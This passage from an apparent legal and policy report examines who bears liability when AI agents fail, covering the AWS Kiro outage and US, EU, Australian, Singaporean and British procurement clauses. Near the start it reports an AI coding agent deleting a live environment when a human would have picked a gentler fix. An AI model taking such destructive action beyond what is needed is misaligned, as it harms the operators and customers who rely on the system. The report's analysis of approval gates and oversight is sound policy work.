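Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

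Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it makes changes. However, it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than intended, according to an article from The Verge in AI Incident Database's *Report 7105* (2026). PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action". Either somebody had turned that default off, or it was still on and somebody presumably approved the deletion. The published accounts do not establish which happened, and different people would be to blame in each case.

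Amazon is partly right, because an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But the access controls explain only how Kiro was able to delete it, not why it did so when an experienced engineer would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second person back in the process.

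Amazon built Kiro, configured it and used it, so no contract had to divide the loss. If a city had bought Kiro and suffered the same outage, Amazon could have used its explanation as a defence, arguing that the product asks before acting and that the city gave it too much access.

### Who should answer for a wider setting

In its reply, Amazon assumes that whoever widens an agent's permissions should answer for the result. This is a reasonable position because the person who turns off approvals usually knows better than the vendor what the agent could damage, and has often seen a warning. If vendors had to pay for every loss in bypass mode, they might also stop offering it to people who use it safely on isolated machines.

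The argument is weaker when the vendor could foresee the change. A vendor that knows its users approve 97% of requests cannot treat each click as a considered decision. The vendor designs the requests and decides how many to send. It can also offer something between constant interruptions and no checks, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. If it offers only those two extremes, it bears some responsibility when tired users choose no checks. Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents*, a law firm's note for customers, accepts that risk can come from the customer's own decisions about permissions, but argues that vendors should not market agents as ready for enterprises while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for unauthorised actions.

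Holding the designer responsible can backfire, though. If Anthropic were liable when its classifier let a harmful command through but not when a user approved one, it would have a reason to return to manual approval. In its own experiment, manual approval let through 86% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier. Anthropic would save money by handing the decision to users, who are less likely to catch the error but would take the blame for missing it, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

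A better rule would judge both designs by whether the default was reasonably safe, given how people actually use the product and what the vendor knew about them. The vendor would answer for an unsafe default and for mistakes in checks that its own software performs. Anyone who removed a check would answer for the added risk if they had the authority to remove it, understood what it did and had a workable alternative. Within an organisation, that would often be the employer. If an administrator could have disabled bypass mode for everyone and did not, the department should not put all the blame on the programmer who used it.

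This rule would require evidence of who changed a setting and when, and sometimes the vendor made the change. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, the mode changed for users who had never chosen one, but not for teams whose administrators had already fixed one. A department that wants a person to approve every command should therefore fix that setting itself, even if it is already the default. The vendor might later argue that the department had rejected a more effective check. To avoid that argument, the department could instead keep auto mode and add rules that always require a person's approval for particular commands, such as those that release software to live systems.

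## United States federal procurement rules for AI

The United States government is a large enough customer to set some of its own contract terms. Two bodies write most of these terms for civilian agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues memoranda on what agencies must do when they use or buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole government can order from, and in the autumn of 2026 it issued an AI clause for those contracts.

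### What agencies must do

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption. OMB wanted agencies to buy AI faster, but it kept safeguards for the riskiest uses.

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal agency that buys an AI agent to decide applications for disability benefits, for example, must test the agent before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who run it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to a person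 where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

All of those duties fall on the agency, and M-25-22 helps it get what it needs from the vendor. Contracts must prohibit the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. They should also let the agency monitor the product's performance and move its data elsewhere, and require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025. Neither M-25-22 nor M-25-21 covers AI in national security systems.

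OMB's memoranda bind agencies but not vendors. An agency has a duty to monitor the agent, but it may have no right to the information it needs if the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) forgets to put the relevant term in the contract.

### Contract remedies in a memorandum about bias

In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only large language models that aim for factual accuracy and ideological neutrality. The memorandum also affects most AI agents, because they contain a language model.

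The contract remedies are the most interesting part of the federal rules on AI bias for a buyer of agents. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies must add transparency requirements to their contracts, and remedies for vendors that fail to meet them. Agencies should also identify which requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe the government triple damages, far more than vendors' usual liability caps would allow.

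OMB told agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and in any case before exercising an option to extend one. Staff must have a way to report outputs that break the principles. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), for example, sets out what its contracting officers must do. OMB's memorandum expires in December 2027.

OMB advised agencies not to ask vendors for sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Agencies should instead ask for enough documentation to judge how the vendor manages risk. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem with agents. A vendor's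 own tests for political bias wouldn't show the benefits agency how often the agent rejects people who qualify, and the vendor could hardly test that without the agency's records.

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA has tried to put federal requirements for AI into a single contract clause, 552.239-7001. It circulated a draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and on 6 March it released a version that alarmed many contractors. GSA planned to add this version to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products.

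The March draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA released it a week after the government broke with Anthropic over almost the same wording, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discusses the draft in that context. Contractors also had to enable officials to oversee the AI, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains. If something went wrong, they had to report it within 72 hours and preserve the related evidence for 90 days, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

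On 17 June GSA published a second version for comment. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA withdrew the broad licence and added a requirement for written warning, with time to fix the problem, before the government could terminate for cause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that GSA limited the licence to the scope of the contract. It also dropped a term related to AI safety guardrails and softened a ban on foreign AI.

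The narrower licence matters if an agency wants to use an agent for something new. Suppose the benefits agency bought its agent to decide applications and later wanted it to search claimants' social media for signs of fraud. The vendor could not have objected to a lawful search under the March wording. Under the June wording, it could object that the agency had not bought the agent for that purpose, and the two sides would have to negotiate.

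Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. GSA then issued a third version as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its own purchasing regulation, before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a regulation. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

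| Subject | Earlier draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the AI for | March: any lawful government purpose | June: the purposes of the contract |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing its AI after termination for cause | March: no cap | October: at most 25% of the affected order |
| Logs | March: part of the AI's output | October: output excludes "technical system-level generated information" |
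| Contracts covered | June: those under which a contractor provides or uses language models | October: those under which the government buys them |
| What the contractor must report within 72 hours | June: any known failure to follow the clause | October: a material violation of the clause |
| When the government may suspend use | June: until the contractor fixes performance problems | October: at any time |
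| Which subcontractors must comply | June: those with particular roles | October: only those that handle government data |
| Political content | June: no partisan or ideological judgements built into the model | October: reasonable efforts to make the model answer factually |

Most of these changes favour contractors, though the wider right to suspend favours the government. The change to logs may matter most for agents.

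### The clause in force

The October clause covers "agentic systems" by name, along with chatbots and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. It applies when the government buys such a product and gives it government data, or the product generates such data. A contractor that uses AI only in its own back office is exempt unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

The clause overrides any vendor terms of service that conflict with it, including "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button. Federal staff who try out a new feature should therefore not be able to sign away the agency's rights under the clause, as a city caseworker might under a vendor's standard terms. But terms that don't conflict with the clause still apply. If a vendor's terms make the customer responsible for checking an agent's work, the vendor can argue that nothing in the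 clause removes that duty.

A contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, but an agent's mistake isn't necessarily a violation. If the benefits agent misread a medical report and rejected an eligible applicant, the contractor might still have kept every promise it made about data and model behaviour. In that case, the clause would not require it to report the mistake.

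The contractor has a separate seven-day deadline for telling the government about changes that materially increase bias, weaken the model's guardrails or degrade its performance. This requirement is broader than the notice OpenAI promised business customers in its May 2025 agreement. But the deadline appears to allow notice after the change, so an agent that decides 500 applications a day could decide 3,500 under a worse model before the agency heard about it. Notice also depends on the contractor recognising that the model has become materially worse at this particular job. M-25-22 advises requiring earlier notice, before a vendor adds new AI features, but an update to an existing model might not count as a new feature.

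The government can look for the problem without relying on the contractor, because the clause lets it run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The benefits agency could rerun a few hundred old applications every week and compare the agent's decisions with the correct ones. It would need staff to do this. It should test the whole agent as well as the model, because a faulty connection to the medical records system could make the agent reject applicants even if the model passed every test.

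If the tests went badly, the agency would have a contractual right to suspend use of the model immediately, without proving that the contractor had breached the contract. The product's controls would determine whether staff could halt the agent halfway through a batch of decisions.

Another provision requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and the necessary technical capability when compliance depends on how someone configures and deploys the model. Farrag and Saber found that vendors' documentation often leaves buyers unsure which safeguards are on by default, but a federal contractor would have to explain the settings that affect compliance with the clause. The contractor would not have to choose safe settings itself. If it gave an agency proper guidance and the agency ignored it, the agency would find it harder to blame the contractor.

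The contractor stays responsible for carrying out the clause, even where another firm supplies the model. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and must pass the clause on to those that work on a model processing government data. A firm is a subcontractor under the clause only if it processes, transmits or handles that data itself. A model developer would probably be covered if the contractor sent benefit applications to the developer's servers. If the contractor instead downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, the developer would not handle the data and would probably have no obligations under the clause, even though the same weakness in the model could cause applications to be wrongly rejected in either case.

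### Logs, approvals and losses

In March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined AI outputs to include logs and any "action produced by the AI System". This definition suited agents unusually well because it would have put the record of an agent's actions under the same terms as the text it generated. The June draft required contractors to disclose the intermediate steps behind an output, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) shows. According to Alston & Bird, some commenters at a public session in July asked GSA to leave logs and metadata out of the definition of outputs.

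GSA seems to have moved partway towards them. The October definition of outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information". Suppose the benefits agent opened an application, compared two medical reports, preferred the older one and recorded a rejection. The contractor could plausibly argue that the record of these steps is technical information generated by its system. The agency could also plausibly answer that it bought decisions about benefits, and that the steps are part of each decision.

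The clause also defines "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. The agent's log might qualify. In a clause about safeguarding data, the definition mainly protects sensitive records, and a rule that keeps a log confidential does not by itself entitle the agency to a copy. A careful contracting officer would list in the order the records the agency needs, including each tool call and the configuration at the time.

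The same approach makes sense for approval gates. M-25-21 makes the agency responsible for human oversight of high-impact AI, and only the agency can decide which rejections need a person's signature. It can then require a product that holds those rejections until someone signs. If it leaves that requirement out of the order, it may buy an agent without the control it needs.

The 25% cap applies only to removal costs, not to the contractor's overall liability. It originates in the executive order on bias, which requires agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning a model after terminating a contract for non-compliance. If the agency's order was worth $2 million and it cost $700,000 to remove the agent and move the data elsewhere, the contractor would pay at most $500,000 and the agency would pay the other $200,000. If the agent had also paid $3 million to people who did not qualify, the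 agency would have to claim that money under other parts of the contract.

Federal buyers start from a somewhat better position than a city that accepts a vendor's standard terms. The government's usual terms for commercial products, in section 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, have long included a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. A precise description of the agent's job therefore gives the agency a legal standard to measure a failure against. The same terms protect the contractor from liability for consequential damages caused by defects. If a vendor's licence excludes the warranty, the contract's order of precedence determines whether the exclusion applies.

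Federal law also bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, so a contract term that makes the government indemnify a vendor without limit is generally unenforceable. By contrast, private companies that build products on OpenAI's models agree to indemnify OpenAI without limit.

### Agents for a dollar

GSA has also used the government's buying power to lower prices. Since 2025 it has negotiated directly with technology companies for all agencies through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide the business version of ChatGPT at $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude. More recent agreements last longer. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that a Maryland software firm will give agencies discounts until the end of September 2028.

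A very low price can weaken the buyer's remedies, because contracts often tie them to what the buyer pays. If a vendor's usual cap of twelve months' fees applied to a $1 purchase, the vendor would owe at most a dollar for most breaches. A remedy set at a quarter of the order's value would provide 25 cents towards the cost of removing the product. An agency that accepts a promotional price should therefore ask for caps in fixed amounts before its staff come to depend on the product, while it can still easily stop using it.

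### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known dispute over federal AI terms was about how the buyer could use the product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused.

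On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government uses this label to exclude suppliers that might spy on or sabotage its systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) says it is normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ended its deals with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred its remaining suppliers from subcontracting work to the company. A vendor that had built an agent on Claude would therefore have had to switch models to keep selling that agent to the Pentagon, although the vendor had no part in the dispute.

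Hegseth's public argument was about authority. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes him as saying that American troops would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". He had a serious point, because Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and the department answers to them, while Anthropic's executives are unelected and do not answer to either for military policy. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, officers could face different rules for two tools in the same operation.

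The department also had a technical worry, which became central in court. The appeals court in Washington asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect how its models work before or after it delivers them or their updates (D.C. Circuit, 2026). A contractual prohibition only gives the vendor grounds to complain or terminate, but a vendor that can change the model could make it refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Commercial buyers are already subject to this kind of control. For instance, Anthropic can switch off Claude Code's automatic mode from its own servers, which a city might regard as a useful safety measure.

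Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for refusing a contract term. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, and the Pentagon could have done that without calling the company a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. It is hard to see why a supplier suspected of sabotage would be safe to rely on for that long. The department could say that it needed time to replace Claude without interrupting its work, but that does less to explain why it called Anthropic a security risk.

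The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. A Pentagon official replied on 3 September that the company was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

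On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

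On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

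Most vendor terms move responsibility towards the buyer. Anthropic's two prohibitions instead limited what the buyer could do and protected people who would never see the contract. A vendor's restriction can therefore act as a control on a powerful customer, including a government. GSA's clause requires contractors to report changes that weaken a model's guardrails, which is some evidence that a customer may want such limits to stay in place.

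This control is fragile, though. The people it protects cannot enforce it, and the vendor can give it up, as Anthropic did with some of its other restrictions on national security work. The vendor may also struggle to learn how a military customer uses its model on classified networks. A customer with other suppliers can also leave. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's prohibitions would not apply to the models that replaced them.

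## Procurement rules and model clauses in the EU, UK, Australia and Singapore

Few public buyers can pressure a vendor the way the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. A city that wants better terms than the vendor's standard ones has to negotiate, and it will probably do better if it brings its own wording. Officials in the EU and Australia have written clauses that buyers can copy. Singapore's digital regulator has published advice on deploying agents, and British departments can buy AI on the government's general purchasing terms. None of this binds a vendor until it signs a contract that includes it, but the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI will bind vendors and buyers directly from December 2027.

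### The EU model clauses

A community of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published model clauses for AI in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI, and a commentary. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding. The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is, according to its disclaimer, a working document and not the Commission's official position.

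The buyer attaches the clauses as a schedule to a main agreement, which covers matters the clauses leave out, such as price. Suppose a housing department in an EU country buys an agent to decide who gets social housing, and attaches the high-risk version of the clauses.

Under article 2, the vendor must identify the risks the agent poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse by staff. It must test the agent before delivery and keep reviewing the risks until the contract ends. The department can insist on tests in its own environment, which helps because the fault may lie in the agent's connection to the housing database. But the vendor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 2 also does not cover the department's own financial losses, so a vendor could comply fully and still supply an agent that wastes money.

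Article 5 requires the agent to be able to log events automatically, in enough detail to trace what it did. The vendor keeps the logs it controls for the length of the contract and then hands them over. Real-time access is optional. A department that leaves it out can still demand information to check the vendor's compliance, but it has no clear right to consult the logs whenever an applicant complains.

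Article 7, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the agent so that staff can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse what it produces, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot. Stopping an agent after it has removed a family from one waiting list but before it has added them to another would leave the family on neither. The department can describe the oversight measures it wants in an optional annex, which comes blank.

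Article 14, on explanations, is optional too. It requires the vendor to help the department explain the agent's role in a decision to the person affected. Its fullest version also covers source code and training data, which many vendors would refuse to hand over and which would do little to help a rejected applicant understand the decision. The department should still hesitate to delete the whole article. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by many high-risk decisions to an explanation from the organisation that made them, so without article 14 the department could have to give an explanation that only the vendor can supply.

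Article 20 lets the department audit the vendor once a year, and again after any "substantial modification". Auditors can interview the vendor's staff and visit its premises, and the department can publish their conclusions. The department pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, for the vendor's reasonable costs. A vendor that misses the deadline for fixing defects found in the audit is automatically in default.

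Two details weaken the audit right. First, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the vendor did not plan for it in its original assessment, so a vendor that describes future model updates in advance may avoid the extra audit. Second, the duty to fix defects, read literally, applies only when the vendor has broken "this article", meaning the audit article. A lawyer should change those words to refer to the whole schedule.

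### What the EU clauses leave out

The schedule has no liability cap and no general rule on compensation. It also doesn't give the buyer a right to suspend the service, set a deadline for reporting incidents or establish which document prevails in a conflict. If the department attaches it to a vendor's standard terms, it could gain a good audit right but still face a liability cap of twelve months' fees. The verification duty in the vendor's terms might also still apply.

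One of the indemnities in Article 18 is better for the buyer than those OpenAI and Anthropic offer. It requires the vendor to cover third-party claims for infringements of data-protection rights that result from using the system. If an agent sent a resident's bank details to a stranger and the resident sued, the city could pass the claim to the vendor. But the main agreement may cap what the vendor pays.

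Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit into the rest of the contract. Buyers also have to fill in the annexes on accuracy, oversight and security themselves, and Sanchez-Graells thinks they need a library of worked examples. This seems right, because a small city is unlikely to know what error rate to demand from an AI housing agent, and small cities have the most to gain from model clauses.

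Others worry that the clauses ask for too much. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* warns that even the light version may be overkill, for example when a marketing department uses AI to draft text and takes responsibility for it. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* adds that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. But an agent needs more care than a drafting tool, even when the law does not class it as high-risk. A city that buys an agent to issue tax refunds would probably start from the light version, although the agent could lose the city hundreds of thousands of euros. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* says the light version covers logging, risk management and human oversight, so the city could strengthen those parts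 and leave out the rest.

### When an agent is high-risk under the AI Act

The Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). The delay affects sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain the duties on logs, oversight and component suppliers.

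Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use; acting without supervision is not enough. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. It also lists decisions about essential public benefits and services. An agent that decides who gets social housing would almost certainly be high-risk, but the agent that handles boiler repairs probably would not, even though a wrongly cancelled repair can make a tenant ill.

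An exception covers systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people. It might cover an agent that sorts housing applications into folders, but it would not cover one that rejects applicants.

A buyer can also make an agent high-risk by accident. Suppose the department buys a general office agent and a manager tells it to rank applicants for social housing. This changes the agent's intended purpose, so under Article 25 the department takes on the duties of a "provider", which normally fall on the vendor. It would have to assess and document a product whose inner workings it cannot see. The original vendor must help, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, which it could do in one sentence of its terms.

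### What the Act will require of vendors and buyers

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the buyer. Under Article 14, the vendor must build a system that people can oversee and stop. Under Article 26, the buyer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 7 of the model clauses repeats much of the vendor's duty but omits the buyer's. The buyer will owe its duty anyway, and no contract can transfer it to the vendor. A department that told a caseworker to approve 200 decisions a day, with no power to overrule the agent, would have trouble showing that it had complied. The buyer's duty therefore gives the caseworker some protection from taking the blame alone.

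Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the buyer each to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Six months is short for a housing decision. If a family complained after eight months, both parties might lawfully have deleted the record. The model clauses are better on this point because the vendor keeps its logs until the contract ends.

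Some of the evidence may be outside both parties' control. The agent's model may run on the developer's servers, and another company may operate a tool the agent uses. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the vendor and the firms that supply parts of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Firms that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

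The department is not a party to the vendor's agreement with the developer and may never see it. Before signing, the department can reasonably ask the vendor whether that agreement entitles the vendor to the developer's logs. If it does not, the vendor's promise to hand over everything it controls may not cover those logs.

Article 26(5) requires a buyer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and tell the vendor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. The buyer must also immediately report any serious incident it identifies. Neither the Act nor the model clauses settle whether the buyer keeps paying for an agent it has had to switch off, so the main agreement should.

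### Australia's contract template

On 17 March 2025, Australia's federal government published model clauses for buying custom-built AI and services in which the seller uses AI. Buyers can adapt them to other purchases, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a note by AGS, the government's legal service. The clauses are not mandatory, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to copy at least some of them.

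The Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the clauses, has since gone further than the EU by publishing a whole contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. The template is also only guidance, and buyers are supposed to tailor it with a lawyer. It has one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for products that the seller also configures or builds. Neither set mentions agents, but both require logs of the system's "decisions" as well as its outputs, and a cancelled repair is easier to describe as a decision than as an output.

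Several of the terms reverse what vendors usually offer. If a seller makes the buyer's staff click "I agree" to its own terms, those terms are unenforceable. The products must be fit for the purpose stated in the contract. The seller may use only the underlying model the buyer has specified or approved, and it remains fully responsible for the product even after the buyer approves the model. The agency also advises buyers of configured or custom-built systems to specify who is responsible for verifying the system's outputs, which vendors' standard terms settle in the vendor's favour by default.

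The buyer's right to approve a new model covers only changes that would break the agreed requirements, such as those on the model's country of origin, its ownership or where it processes data. An update that made the boiler agent more likely to treat requests as duplicates would break none of these. A buyer that wants a say over updates can get one by writing the model's version, or a minimum test score, into its requirements.

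The off-the-shelf clauses also contain a drafting error. The clause that lets the buyer approve or reject a model cites clause numbers from the other set, which the agency tells buyers to delete. A court might well work out what the parties meant, but correcting the numbers would cost less than litigation.

The seller must notify the buyer immediately of any known or suspected "AI incident" or "AI hazard". Buyers can add other triggers for this notice, such as incorrect outputs or unintended behaviour. The refund agent's buyer should add both, because its agent could send thousands of wrong payments without any security breach or malfunction.

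The system must also have a circuit breaker that lets the buyer stop it immediately, either through an accessible control or by instructing the seller. In the off-the-shelf version, the seller must stop the system whenever it learns of an incident or hazard. The version for configured products makes an exception where stopping would cause worse, irreversible harm. The off-the-shelf version should include the same exception, because if the boiler agent stopped without warning on a winter night, urgent requests could go unread until morning.

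The broadest promise is that the system "does not cause harm to any person". If a tenant fell ill because the agent cancelled a repair, the seller would have broken this promise, except to the extent that the department contributed to the harm. The cap on liability would not apply to the tenant's injury. No seller can be sure of keeping this promise, and many will presumably try to have it removed or charge for the risk.

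For most other losses, the default cap is three times the total price of the contract. If a city signed for three years at $240,000 a year, the cap would be $2.16 million, nine times the usual cap of twelve months' fees. That would cover the $840,000 lost to wrong refunds. The contract excludes lost profits and damage to reputation but not indirect loss in general, so the seller would also find it harder to avoid paying the clean-up costs. The city would still have to prove a breach, and the seller's indemnity shrinks in proportion to the city's own fault. If the city's failure to check weekly totals accounted for 30% of the loss, the seller would pay $588,000 under the indemnity.

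### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). It applies to both private companies and public bodies, and contains advice rather than contract clauses.

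It is also the only one of these documents written entirely about agents. It holds the organisations that buy and deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for the agents' actions. IMDA divides the work inside the organisation among product teams, security staff, users and senior managers, who decide what agents may be used for. At the accounting firm PwC, for example, the technical team monitors changes to the model behind its report-writing agent, so the employees who review the drafts do not have to watch for those changes.

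Buyers should ask vendors for security and control features, including logs of an agent's tool calls and access history. If the vendor cannot provide them, IMDA suggests using something else or giving the agent less to do. Even a buyer with no bargaining power can follow this advice, because any buyer can keep sensitive data away from an agent, whatever the vendor's terms.

The framework is also more realistic about approvals than the EU and Australian clauses, which mostly ensure that people are able to intervene. IMDA recommends measuring whether they do, by tracking how often reviewers reject the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything, as many of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command appeared, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting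 a request that any careful reviewer would refuse. If the approval system fails, the agent's actions should be blocked by default.

### Buying AI in Britain

British guidance on buying AI addresses government departments and puts no duties on vendors. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 asks departments to keep meaningful human control over AI and to involve their commercial staff from the start. Procurement guidelines from 2020 advise against opaque algorithms and dependence on a single vendor. Both documents cover AI in general, so a department buying an agent must work out what meaningful control requires when the agent takes several steps a second.

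The binding terms are in the order a department places. In January 2026, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) placed a six-month order through the government's purchasing system for AI. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* combines the government's core terms with the department's own specification. It states that "no other Supplier terms are part of the Order Contract", including any that the supplier presents on delivery, so a vendor would struggle to add its standard verification duty later.

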